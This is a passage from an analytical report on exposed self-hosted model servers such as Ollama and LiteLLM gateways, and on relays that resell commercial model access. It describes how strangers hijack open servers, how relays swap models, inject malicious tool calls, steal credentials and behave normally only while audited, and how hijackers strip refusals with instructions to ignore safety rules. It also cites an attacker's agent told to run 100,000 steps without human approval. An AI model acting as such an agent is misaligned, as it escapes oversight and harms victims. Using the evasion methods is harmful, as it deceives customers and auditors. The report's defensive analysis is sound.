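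These routes may explain why *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) says that Ollama is public by default, while Ollama's documentation says that it isn't. An ordinary installation is not public, but someone who follows the Docker example ends up with a public server. Hou and colleagues attribute the exposure partly to tools whose makers assumed a trusted local environment and put ease of use first. The tools' instructions concentrate on getting a first answer out of the model, and login options are often switched off or poorly explained.

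### Counting open servers

Hou and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine that indexes internet-connected machines, to look for public copies of 15 programs for running or using AI models. They recognized each program by signs such as its page title. By April 20, 2025, they had found 320,102 public services, including 155,423 copies of Ollama.

The total is much larger than the number of open models. It includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, a general programming tool, and 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, a chat page that normally requires a login. It also counts each service separately, even when several share a machine. For example, 6,206 services under one domain name ran from two network addresses.

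SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, covered only Ollama but tracked it for 293 days. The scanners made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts, or machines with their own network address. That is the total for the whole period, not the number open at once. About 63,000 of the hosts (36%) appeared exactly once. Some of these were probably brief experiments, and others may have been home computers counted again under a new address, since many internet providers change their customers' addresses periodically.

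About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all observations, or roughly 240 sightings per host. That would fit a scan that recorded each open host about once a day. If so, an average of about 25,000 hosts were open on any one day (7.23 million observations divided by 293 days), a seventh of the headline figure.

Counts made at a single moment support this estimate. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on 21,100 hosts on one day that September. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites nearly 20,000 on Shodan, another search engine for internet-connected machines, and contrasts this with the 152,137 that a different study accumulated over 362 days.

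It is less clear whether the number is growing. In September 2025, Cisco reported finding just over 1,100 Ollama servers through Shodan. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated the search in April 2026, found more than 25,000, and concluded that better indexing by Shodan could explain only part of the rise. But Censys had already counted 21,100 in the month of Cisco's report, so better indexing probably explains most of the rise. On November 10, 2026, the security company Rapid7 found only 7,675 open Ollama servers, according to Cornelißen. Different scanners cover different parts of the internet, so this lower count doesn't prove a decline.

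Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, reports that Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI software to the internet in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. The largest group, with 113,926 servers, runs n8n, a tool for automating office tasks that stores the credentials for the systems it connects. Censys cautions that exposure alone doesn't prove a server is vulnerable.

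### How many servers answer

A stranger who reaches an Ollama server may not be able to use it. The owner may require a login, or the machine may be too slow to answer before the connection times out. Many servers have no model running, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* reports that about 80% of the servers in Cisco's study were dormant. The server may also be a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to record attacks.

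Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, counted a machine as an open AI server only if it accepted a connection on the usual port (a numbered channel for network traffic), replied as a known AI program would, and named a model it offered. They confirmed one open Ollama server among 281.9 million devices at the edges of networks. Most of these devices were routers, which hardly anyone would use to run a model, so the result doesn't show that open servers are rare elsewhere.

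The most direct test is to send a request and see whether the model replies, which Censys did in September 2025. More than half of the hosts it had found were in one of Amazon's networks, and most of those offered 49 or more services each, which is typical of honeypots. Censys removed suspicious hosts, leaving about 10,600, and asked every listed model on each of them what its purpose and prompt were. About 1,500 hosts returned an answer to at least one of the questions.

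In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr describes a similar test that the security company Intruder ran in 2026. Intruder looked for servers under web addresses beginning with words such as "ai" or "llm", and sent "Hello" to each Ollama server that listed a model.

| Study | Ollama servers tested | Test | Share that responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | A sample of 384 | Calls to the chat function without a password | 57% |
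| Censys | About 10,600, after removing likely honeypots | Two questions | 14% |
| Marr | Over 5,000 that listed a model | "Hello" | 31% |

Marr compares the 31% with Cisco's 2025 figure and concludes that the problem is getting worse. The comparison is weak because Intruder tested only servers that listed a model, while Cisco's figure was a share of all the servers it found. The high result from Hou and colleagues may be partly due to honeypots, which are built to respond. Amazon hosted 88,257 of the services in their count, more than any other company.

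Censys's result is probably the best guide, because Censys removed likely decoys and counted only servers that answered. It suggests that a stranger could use between one thousand and a few thousand Ollama servers at a given moment. The number usable at some point in a year would be higher, since a server that fails to answer today may work tomorrow.

SentinelLABS found that about 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model use other software to run a search, read a file or execute code. It considers this the most serious risk in its study. But the label means only that the model can call tools, as many recent models can. It doesn't show that the owner connected any, so 48% is better read as an upper limit on the share of hosts with tools connected.

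### Open gateways

LiteLLM, a popular free gateway, can pass an organisation's requests to more than 100 providers of AI models. It can hold the organisation's key for each of them, and every prompt and answer goes through it. If the gateway is open, a stranger can use all the models behind it without seeing a key.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz examined 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. About 295 of them (9.6%) either accepted the default master key, which anyone can look up, or required no login. LiteLLM used to treat every visitor as an administrator by default if the owner hadn't set up a login, but it has since changed this. Wiz also found a flaw in one of LiteLLM's login checks that let strangers into hundreds of public gateways. LiteLLM has released a fix, but attackers are exploiting the flaw on gateways whose owners haven't installed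 it.

An open gateway gives strangers access to better models than most Ollama servers do. The commercial provider's filters still apply, but the strangers' requests appear to come from a paying customer, as they would with the garden shop's copied key. If the provider notices something wrong, it can suspend that customer's key, but this would also cut off the customer's own staff.

Ollama servers can create the same problem. Ollama offers larger models that run in its own cloud, and Rapid7 found at least one of these listed on 79% of open servers. If the owner has signed in to an Ollama account on such a server, a stranger could use the cloud models through it without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no prompts to the servers, so it doesn't know how many owners were signed in. Intruder did send prompts, and Marr reports that 518 of the models it identified were frontier models from companies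 such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, available through people's Ollama servers.

### What outsiders do with an open server

Most visitors to exposed systems only check what is running on them. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 online decoys that looked like carelessly configured model servers and gateways. In four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 network addresses. Roughly three quarters of the requests were for information such as a list of models or a version number. Only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate something.

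Elzer and colleagues saw a similar pattern with four decoys between June 29 and September 20, 2026. They recorded 290,887 interactions, most of them automated, from 2,793 addresses. A single address made 63,690 requests to one type of decoy. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how many people are looking for open servers.

Some visitors check which model they have found. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded tens of thousands of harmless questions, such as how many states are in the United States. It thinks the senders wanted to identify the model without setting off alarms.

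Computing time is the simplest thing to steal. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) that the thieves use. A hijacker needs no account and has no quota, while the owner pays for the electricity or the rented server. Thieves can also resell access. Lenhard mentions a market that sells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk.

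In 2026, several companies caught attackers using AI models on other people's servers. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described an attacker who connected an open Ollama server to a hacking tool that makes hundreds of requests to a model. Between March and May, Zenity Labs saw three operators connect hacking or reverse-engineering tools to its decoys. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that a decoy run by Symantec captured the complete instructions for an AI agent. The agent was to find new targets, steal passwords and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Using a stranger's model keeps attackers anonymous and protects them from account bans.

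These companies ran decoys, so their evidence shows what attackers attempted, not how well those attempts would work on a real server. Most exposed models are small. In Censys's data, about 87% of the running models took up less than 10 gigabytes, so they could fit on a good home graphics card. Models of that size can write spam and phishing messages, but they would probably lose track of a complicated attack long before the 100,000th step. An open gateway would be far more useful to an agent attempting such an attack, if the commercial provider's safeguards didn't stop it.

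Rapid7's scan found signs of outside interference in the public model lists of 4,209 of the 7,675 Ollama servers, or 54.8%. When an outsider downloads or creates a model on a server, it appears in that server's list. On 3,091 servers, the signs included odd names that outsiders seem to have left as markers. On 1,190 servers, the list contained GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus together. Nobody can download those three models, so these entries were presumably small models with false names.

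Some of the markers dated from June and were still there in November, so for five months the owners had either not looked at their list or not recognised what was on it. The markers show that outsiders could give the servers commands, but they don't prove that anyone stole data. On 55 servers, the names suggested attempts to read files containing passwords and similar secrets, but Rapid7 couldn't tell whether the attempts had succeeded.

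For an organisation, the contents of connected systems may matter more than the computing time. Rapid7 found that 28% of the open servers also had embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. It suspects many of these servers are connected to collections of internal documents. If the search software is also open, a stranger could ask it for a summary of the company's plans. Intruder found more than 90 open installations of Flowise, a tool for building AI agents, in government, finance and other sectors. One of them had many saved credentials. Flowise hid the passwords, but a visitor might still have been able to use the connected tools.

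An open server can also harm its owner. Some of Lenhard's visitors tried to replace the model on his decoys with their own. If that worked on a real server, the owner's programs would keep sending questions to the new model and acting on its answers, including any instructions to run a tool.

### Making open servers rarer

Requiring a password by default would probably help most. Intruder found more than 12,000 copies of Open WebUI online, and only 24 (0.2%) lacked a login. By comparison, 31% of Ollama servers responded to a greeting. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the default, because people install Open WebUI to share a model and so are more likely to think about who can log in.

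Adding a password to Ollama now would break the many programs that call it without one. Ollama could avoid most of this breakage by requiring a password only when it accepts connections from other machines. People who share a model around the house would still have to copy a password into each program once. Each installation would also need its own password, or the password would become another published default key like LiteLLM's. A login on the chat page isn't enough by itself. If the garden shop puts Open WebUI in front of Ollama but leaves Ollama's own port open, a stranger can bypass the login by connecting directly to that port.

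Ollama can't tell from its own settings whether a server has become public, which makes it hard to warn the owner when that happens. The setting that exposed the shop's rented server was harmless in the office, because the router blocked outside connections. A warning every time somebody changes the setting would usually be a false alarm, and people would learn to ignore it. Ollama could instead warn the owner when a request arrives from an outside address, but on a rented server nobody may be looking at the screen. Cornelißen recommends that owners test their servers from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection. This takes a minute, but only people who already suspect a problem will do it.

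Outside scanners can find open servers whose owners don't know they are open. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans for 15 AI hacking tools left exposed, and the foundation sends reports to network operators who subscribe. The same approach would suit open model servers. It would work best for the 23,000 or so hosts that stay online for long periods, since a notice about a server that was up for one afternoon would arrive too late.

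Finding the owner of an exposed host is difficult because a scan shows only a network address. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. For a home connection, only the internet provider knows which customer was using the address, and it may not pass on a warning. People who run scans also have to decide how thoroughly to test a host. A list of models doesn't prove that strangers can use them, but sending a question, as Censys and Intruder did, means briefly using somebody's computer without permission.

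Hosting companies know who their customers are and can contact them or disconnect a server. Large cloud companies hosted about 32% of the servers SentinelLABS saw, and smaller hosting firms hosted more. Hosting companies could also block Ollama's usual port unless a customer asks them to open it. That would have protected the garden shop, but it would miss many other servers. Censys found that more than a quarter of Ollama servers used a different port, some perhaps because their owners hoped nobody would look there. Several hosting companies publish guides to installing Ollama and could easily add a login step to them.

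There is some evidence that filtering by network operators reduces the number of exposed services. Xie and colleagues scanned networks in India, China and the United States and compared the results with a 2021 study of the same networks. They found nearly five times as many devices but far fewer exposed services. Open web services on one common port fell from 3.5 million to 78,000. They attribute the drop in exposed services to tighter filtering by internet providers. The newer scan covered only part of each network, so the true fall may be smaller, but partial scanning can't explain why the number of devices rose while exposed services dropped.

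### What the model's developer can do

When Truffle Security reported the website keys that gave access to Gemini, Google could block them in its own systems without contacting the website owners. It can't do this for open servers running Gemma 2, an open-weight model family it also develops. Gemma 2 was the third most common family on the hosts SentinelLABS saw, after Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2. An open Gemma server never contacts Google, so Google doesn't know that it exists, who is using it or what for. Existing servers would keep working even if Google stopped offering Gemma for download.

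Each copy of a model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but the owner or a hijacker can weaken them. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. This illustrates the general objection that controlled interfaces can't contain a model whose weights are public.

SentinelLABS notes that responsibility is spread across thousands of homes and server rooms, while nearly all of them depend on models from a few companies. It wants those companies to monitor what happens after a release and help coordinate responses to misuse. They could, for example, publish safer installation instructions with the next model. But only the server's owner and, in some cases, its hosting company or internet provider can close an existing route. Ollama's makers can improve the next version, but a server that nobody maintains is unlikely to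 receive it.

### Reasons to run a model at home

None of this is a good reason to give up self-hosting. Elzer and colleagues list lower costs, privacy and control among the reasons people do it, and TechRadar adds faster responses. A clinic that summarises patients' letters on its own computer doesn't have to send them to another company. It also avoids a charge for each letter, which adds up over thousands of letters, although it has to buy and maintain the machine.

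The clinic also doesn't depend on a provider's decisions. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026, people running their own models could keep working. Hugging Face could investigate the break-in on its systems in July because it had an open-weight model that didn't refuse to help.

However, self-hosting protects privacy only if the server is closed to outsiders. Marr reports that some of the servers that responded to Intruder's greeting were clearly meant for sensitive medical data. Ollama doesn't store conversations, so an open port wouldn't automatically reveal the clinic's letters, but a connected document store could. A commercial provider would at least have required a login. The clinic can have both privacy and a login if it keeps Ollama's default setting and has staff connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that admits only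 people with an account. Someone at the clinic has to know that this is necessary, but small organisations often have nobody responsible for it.

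## Resold access to commercial models

The operator of a relay sells access deliberately, unlike the owner of an open gateway, who never meant to give strangers access. The operator holds accounts with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and charges customers to send requests through them, usually in breach of the provider's terms.

### How a relay works

Suppose the garden tool shop's developer wants to cut the chatbot's running costs and finds a website that sells access to the same model at half the official price. The developer pays a small deposit, gets a key from the relay, and changes the endpoint address and key in the chatbot's settings. The rest of the program stays the same because relays accept requests in the provider's format.

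When a customer asks about her parcel, the shop's server now sends the question to the relay. The relay checks the shop's key, picks one of its own accounts with the provider, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. It then returns the answer and deducts the cost from the shop's deposit. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the relay can read all of this despite the encryption. The shop's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which opens a second one to the provider. The relay therefore has the question and the answer as plain text and can change either.

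Only the relay's operator knows both who sent a request and which model answered it. The provider sees a request from one of the relay's accounts, while the shop sees an answer with a model's name attached, but the relay can put any name there.

Running a relay takes little skill. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the security company Team Cymru surveyed relays and found that most ran a free program called sub2api or its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. The program bills each customer separately and can turn a flat-rate subscription into API access. Its GitHub page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sell access through relays, seven sell residential proxies (which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes), and two sell AI accounts. Team Cymru believes that account sellers exploit promotional offers and may also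 use stolen credentials.

Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning, and its count later passed 80,000. It counted servers, so a business that runs fifty appears fifty times, and someone who installed sub2api to share an account with friends may appear too. The evidence that relays serve China comes from one cluster in the United States, where 304 relays received connections from more than 4,000 IP addresses in China and Hong Kong. It doesn't show who uses the other relays.

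### Why people buy from relays

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, attribute the demand for resold access to high official prices, payment barriers and regional bans. People in China, Russia and Iran can't reach OpenAI's API directly, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it doesn't support. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such sellers advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. They send customers' requests through accounts they registered abroad.

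Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays in *What the Middleman Delivers*. Ten charged less than the official API, and one of those charged half as much. A relay can undercut the provider by collecting promotional credits, sharing a subscription among many customers, using stolen credentials, or answering with a cheaper model than the customer paid for.

The other ten charged the official price or more, so low prices can't be the only attraction. A developer who wants to try models from several companies may prefer one account and one bill, and someone whose card the provider rejects may be willing to pay extra.

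### Documented and undocumented resellers

Reselling a model is sometimes allowed. Microsoft, for instance, offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud by agreement. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate documented channels from what they call shadow APIs, and a buyer could check most of their criteria before paying.

| | Documented channel | Shadow API |
|---|---|---|
| Where requests go | Published | Not published |
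| Whose credential reaches the provider | The customer's own | The reseller's |
| Who runs the service | A company that anyone can look up | Usually an individual |
| Terms of service and privacy policy | Available | Often missing |
| Regions served | Only those the provider allows | Restricted regions too |
| Payment | Company invoice | An individual's Alipay or WeChat account, or dollars |

Zhang and colleagues called a service a shadow API if it got around regional restrictions, sold access through its own credentials or credits, and didn't publish where it sent requests. They excluded OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, because it discloses its routing.

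The researchers identified 17 shadow APIs. People whose identities could not be verified ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers finished their paper. Customers with deposits at those four would have had trouble finding anyone to ask for a refund.

The published route is probably the most useful criterion, because the buyer can check it with the provider. A registered company with a well-written privacy policy could still send requests to the wrong model.

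### Models that don't match the label

To find the services, Zhang and colleagues looked at papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects whose code called a language model through an API, 21 used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for those APIs' addresses and eventually found the 17 services in the code of 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of these papers.

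Researchers tested three popular services that each sold access to the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. A fingerprinting program sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed because their answers most resembled those of a different model from the one being sold.

| Model on sale | Model the answers resembled | Endpoints |
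|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length before answering | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Another version of the same model | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
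| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |

In six cases the answers resembled a weaker model, which suggests that someone was saving money at the customer's expense. In four others they resembled a newer or larger model from the same company. A dishonest seller would have little reason to supply a better model, although one service charged about seven times the official price for its supposed Gemini 2.0 Flash. Careless routing or errors by the fingerprinting program could explain these four cases. The program was right 96% of the time in a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering. That trial included the Gemini substitution, but not GPT-5 answering in place of GPT-5-mini. The 45.83% figure is therefore a fair estimate of how often the label was wrong at these three services, but it overstates how often they cheated customers with an inferior model.

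An endpoint could also pass the identity check and still give bad answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, yet its score on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell from 83.82% through Google's API to about 37% through the relays. One question described a woman in labour who is bleeding heavily and asks to transfer from a hospital that isn't equipped for her. Google's API answered correctly in all three attempts, and every relay gave the same wrong answer each time.

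Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays used the real model but turned off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. This would explain the result, but it is odd that three separate services fell to almost exactly the same score. They may all have bought access from the same wholesaler. The relays' software may instead have mishandled a setting in the test, since 11 of the 17 services use closely related open-source programs.

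Even an honest mistake of this kind is serious for AI safety research. Zhang and colleagues used a known trick to get harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API and about 0.67 through the relays. A safety paper that used one of the relays would have made Google's model look safer than it was. Zhang and colleagues don't allege misconduct in the 187 papers, since most were written before anyone had publicised the problem. They ask researchers to name the endpoint they used and to keep checking it during a study.

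The audit ran from September to December 2025 and covered three services that the researchers chose partly for their popularity. It can't show how the other 14 behaved, or how any of them behave now.

### Wrong answers, disabled tools and extra tokens

Wu and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in October 2026. For each model they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times at each relay and compared the share of correct answers with the official API's. They flagged a relay if the gap was too large to be explained by chance under their rules.

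They flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the result suggests a link with price but doesn't establish one. The gaps in accuracy varied widely. At one cheap relay, Opus 5 got 41% of its answers right, compared with 100% through Anthropic's API. They flagged another relay for a gap of less than six percentage points.

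A relay can be flagged without having swapped the model. One flagged relay surrounded each request with what looked like instructions for a coding tool, which could have made the real model answer differently. The test can also miss relays that do swap models. The researchers simulated a relay that secretly sends a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, and the test detected this in only 4% of the simulations.

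Relays also change over time. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven gained or lost a flag. One relay that had matched the official API now scored 25 points below it on Astra. Some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet, while other answers to the same question were correct. This would be consistent with the relay having begun to send part of its traffic to an older model. A buyer who tests a relay only once, when signing up, could easily miss such a change.

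Four relays also returned tool calls when the request had told the model not to use tools. Of these 30 calls, 24 came from one relay. The calls named a harmless dummy tool, and none appeared in the second round. But a program can't count on a relay to respect its restrictions, so it needs to check each tool call before acting on it.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one short question to Astra, OpenAI's API counted 36 tokens and three of the relays counted about 4,400. Each relay had either added hidden instructions or changed the count. Wu and colleagues could compare charges with account balances at six relays, and at all six the charges matched the reported tokens to the cent. One of the six was among the five with large surpluses, so its customers pay for the extra tokens.

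The extra tokens at that relay were mostly cached input, text that a provider has recently processed and bills at a discount. Cached input still made up about 29% of the relay's charge for the Astra tests. A programmer who sends 100,000 tokens of code at a time would hardly notice an extra 4,200, but the garden shop would, because its customers' questions are only a sentence or two long.

Wu and colleagues chose the 20 relays from services that had English websites, took cards or PayPal, and required a deposit of no more than $15. They added some relays after a pilot had produced early results, and they sent every request from the United States. The sample was therefore not random, and the study provides little evidence about the sellers in Feldman's Beijing office building, whose customers pay in yuan.

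### Relays that attack their customers

A relay can harm its users in more serious ways than overcharging them. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 routers, a term that covers relays and similar services that pass requests on to a model. Nine routers inserted malicious tool calls into answers, two adapted their behaviour to avoid detection, and 18 misused credentials that passed through them.

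Xie and colleagues explain how such attacks work. Suppose a programmer's AI agent asks a model how to fix a broken program, and the model replies with a command to install a common software package. The relay changes one letter in the package's name, so the agent installs an attacker's package instead. The relay can also wait for a trigger, such as a keyword or a certain number of requests, and behave normally while an auditor tests it. Stealing a password from the programmer's request is even easier, because the relay returns the model's answer unchanged and gives the programmer no reason for suspicion.

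Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to requests about code and software setup. This doesn't contradict the study of 428 routers. If 2% of relays insert malicious commands, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. The requests were also short and contained no passwords, so they would have given a selective attacker little to steal.

These rates are worrying across a whole profession, even though they are low for a single purchase. If a thousand programmers each picked one of the 428 routers at random, about 40 would choose one that misused credentials.

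### What the provider sees

The provider's main worry is that relay customers will use the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic and other providers forbid customers to use the outputs to train competing models.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, or train their own models on its outputs. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to MiniMax. Because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, the companies allegedly bought it from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced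 accounts that Anthropic banned, and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

The campaigns together made about 16.55 million exchanges, or about 690 per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns ran, but if they lasted three months, the average account sent fewer than eight requests a day. A programmer with an AI coding tool can send more than that in ten minutes. Any limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also stop most paying customers.

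Some accounts were busier than average. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which must have sent more than 3,400 requests each. Over three months, that is still only about 40 a day, which is ordinary for a professional programmer.

The requests could also look ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might send. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all exercising the same narrow skill. Anthropic also noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

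The alleged numbers have grown since. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic also accused operators linked to the technology company Alibaba in June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave a much higher total. According to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over a period that began in May, and had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs.

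### Whether distillation is theft

None of the three companies Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

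China's government has replied more directly. In a statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*). Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry repeated the argument in September, called the American position a double standard, and threatened countermeasures.

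Some Western commentators also have doubts. Fortune (2026) questioned where the line falls between wrongdoing and standard industry practice, and noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects that the companies used false accounts, broke its terms and evaded its regional ban. Pointing out that distillation is common doesn't answer this objection. But the critics are right that the terms protect Anthropic's business, since they bar American rivals as well as Chinese ones from training on Claude's answers. Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would let dangerous abilities spread. This argument is stronger for models that gain advanced hacking skills than for models that learn to write better sales reports.

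Outsiders can't easily check the accusations. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, request data and information from industry partners, but it hasn't published the underlying records. The US government advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) supports Anthropic's account, naming six companies and describing distillation as the core of their strategy.

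The advisory contains at least one error, though. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until the second half of 2025, and R1 had been available since the beginning of that year. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to ask for the evidence behind the advisory's other details.

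The relay traffic is ambiguous. Team Cymru saw 17 relays send about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API in eight days and receive only about 1.4 gigabytes back. It thought this could be large-scale automated querying but couldn't read the messages. Ordinary programming could look much the same, because coding tools resend the conversation and the relevant files at each step. A company collecting answers to train a model would presumably want more text back.

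### Checking customers and comparing accounts

Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. People who can't easily pay the full price also rely on these routes, so a student without the right documents may lose access because of somebody else's fraud.

Identity checks raise the price of a fraudulent account, but a buyer can pay someone else to pass them. If a verified account costs $20 on the black market and is used for 690 exchanges, it adds about three cents to the cost of each, which a company training a large model can afford. If the provider bans the account after 50 exchanges, the added cost rises to 40 cents each. Checks therefore work much better when the provider also detects fraud quickly.

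To find coordinated activity, a provider has to compare accounts with each other. Anthropic has built systems to do this, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. But 300 students doing the same homework can also look coordinated. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that finds every fraud but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag about 100,000 honest customers, or about four for every fraudulent account. The provider would need a second check before banning anyone, and the fraudsters could keep working in the meantime.

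Comparing prompts across accounts also requires reading, or at least processing, what customers write. This is awkward for banks and law firms that want Anthropic to keep none of their data.

The three agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training without revealing that the provider has noticed. But a relay mixes many customers' requests in the same accounts, so a student in Shanghai might get a worse answer because another customer was training a model. An honest customer whom the provider flagged by mistake could also get worse answers, and neither would know. Providers would in effect be supplying something other than the advertised model, which is what Zhang and colleagues criticised relays for doing.

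### Sharing information between companies

A company that wants to distil several models can spread its requests among providers and cloud platforms, so each sees only part of the campaign. Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as suspicious network addresses, with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Team Cymru has also given the affected providers the addresses of the relays it found.

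Such lists go out of date quickly. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company hosted more than about 11% of them, so an operator whose server is blocked can rent another elsewhere. Blocking residential proxies is riskier because the address may belong to a household that has nothing to do with the relay. Sharing lists also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly lists a small business as fraudulent, the business could lose access to several providers on the same day and may be unable to find out which of them made the error.

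### Hardware that proves what a relay forwards

Xie and colleagues give customers a way to check the relay code that handles their messages. They put this code inside an enclave, a section of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which code is running there, and the customer's software sends nothing until that statement matches the expected code.

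The relay's operator still checks keys, chooses accounts and sends bills, but can no longer read or change the messages. All four kinds of attack that Xie and colleagues tried worked on an ordinary relay and failed on this one. The protection added about six milliseconds per request. With this relay, the provider would receive the garden shop customer's question as she wrote it, and nobody would tamper with the answer on the way back.

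The signed statement proves which code is running, but not that the code is harmless, so somebody has to inspect it. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make inspection practical. When they planted ten faults, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages.

This would help buyers much more than providers. An enclave can't show whether the relay's accounts are fraudulent or where its customers live, and a relay that people can trust would probably attract more customers. Operators who profit from swapping models have no reason to adopt an enclave unless buyers refuse to use relays without one.

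### Whether regional bans create the market

Zhang and colleagues blame regional bans and high prices for the growth of shadow APIs. Most of the researchers whose papers they found work in places such as China, where access is restricted. These researchers need to test the leading models to publish at the leading conferences. They can't buy access directly, and the sellers in Beijing depend on customers like them.

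The bans may also make distillation harder to detect. Honest researchers who can't open accounts in their own names use the same relays as distillers, and their requests help hide the distillers' requests. If a university in Shanghai could open its own account, it would have less reason to use a relay, and the remaining relay traffic would be more suspicious on average.

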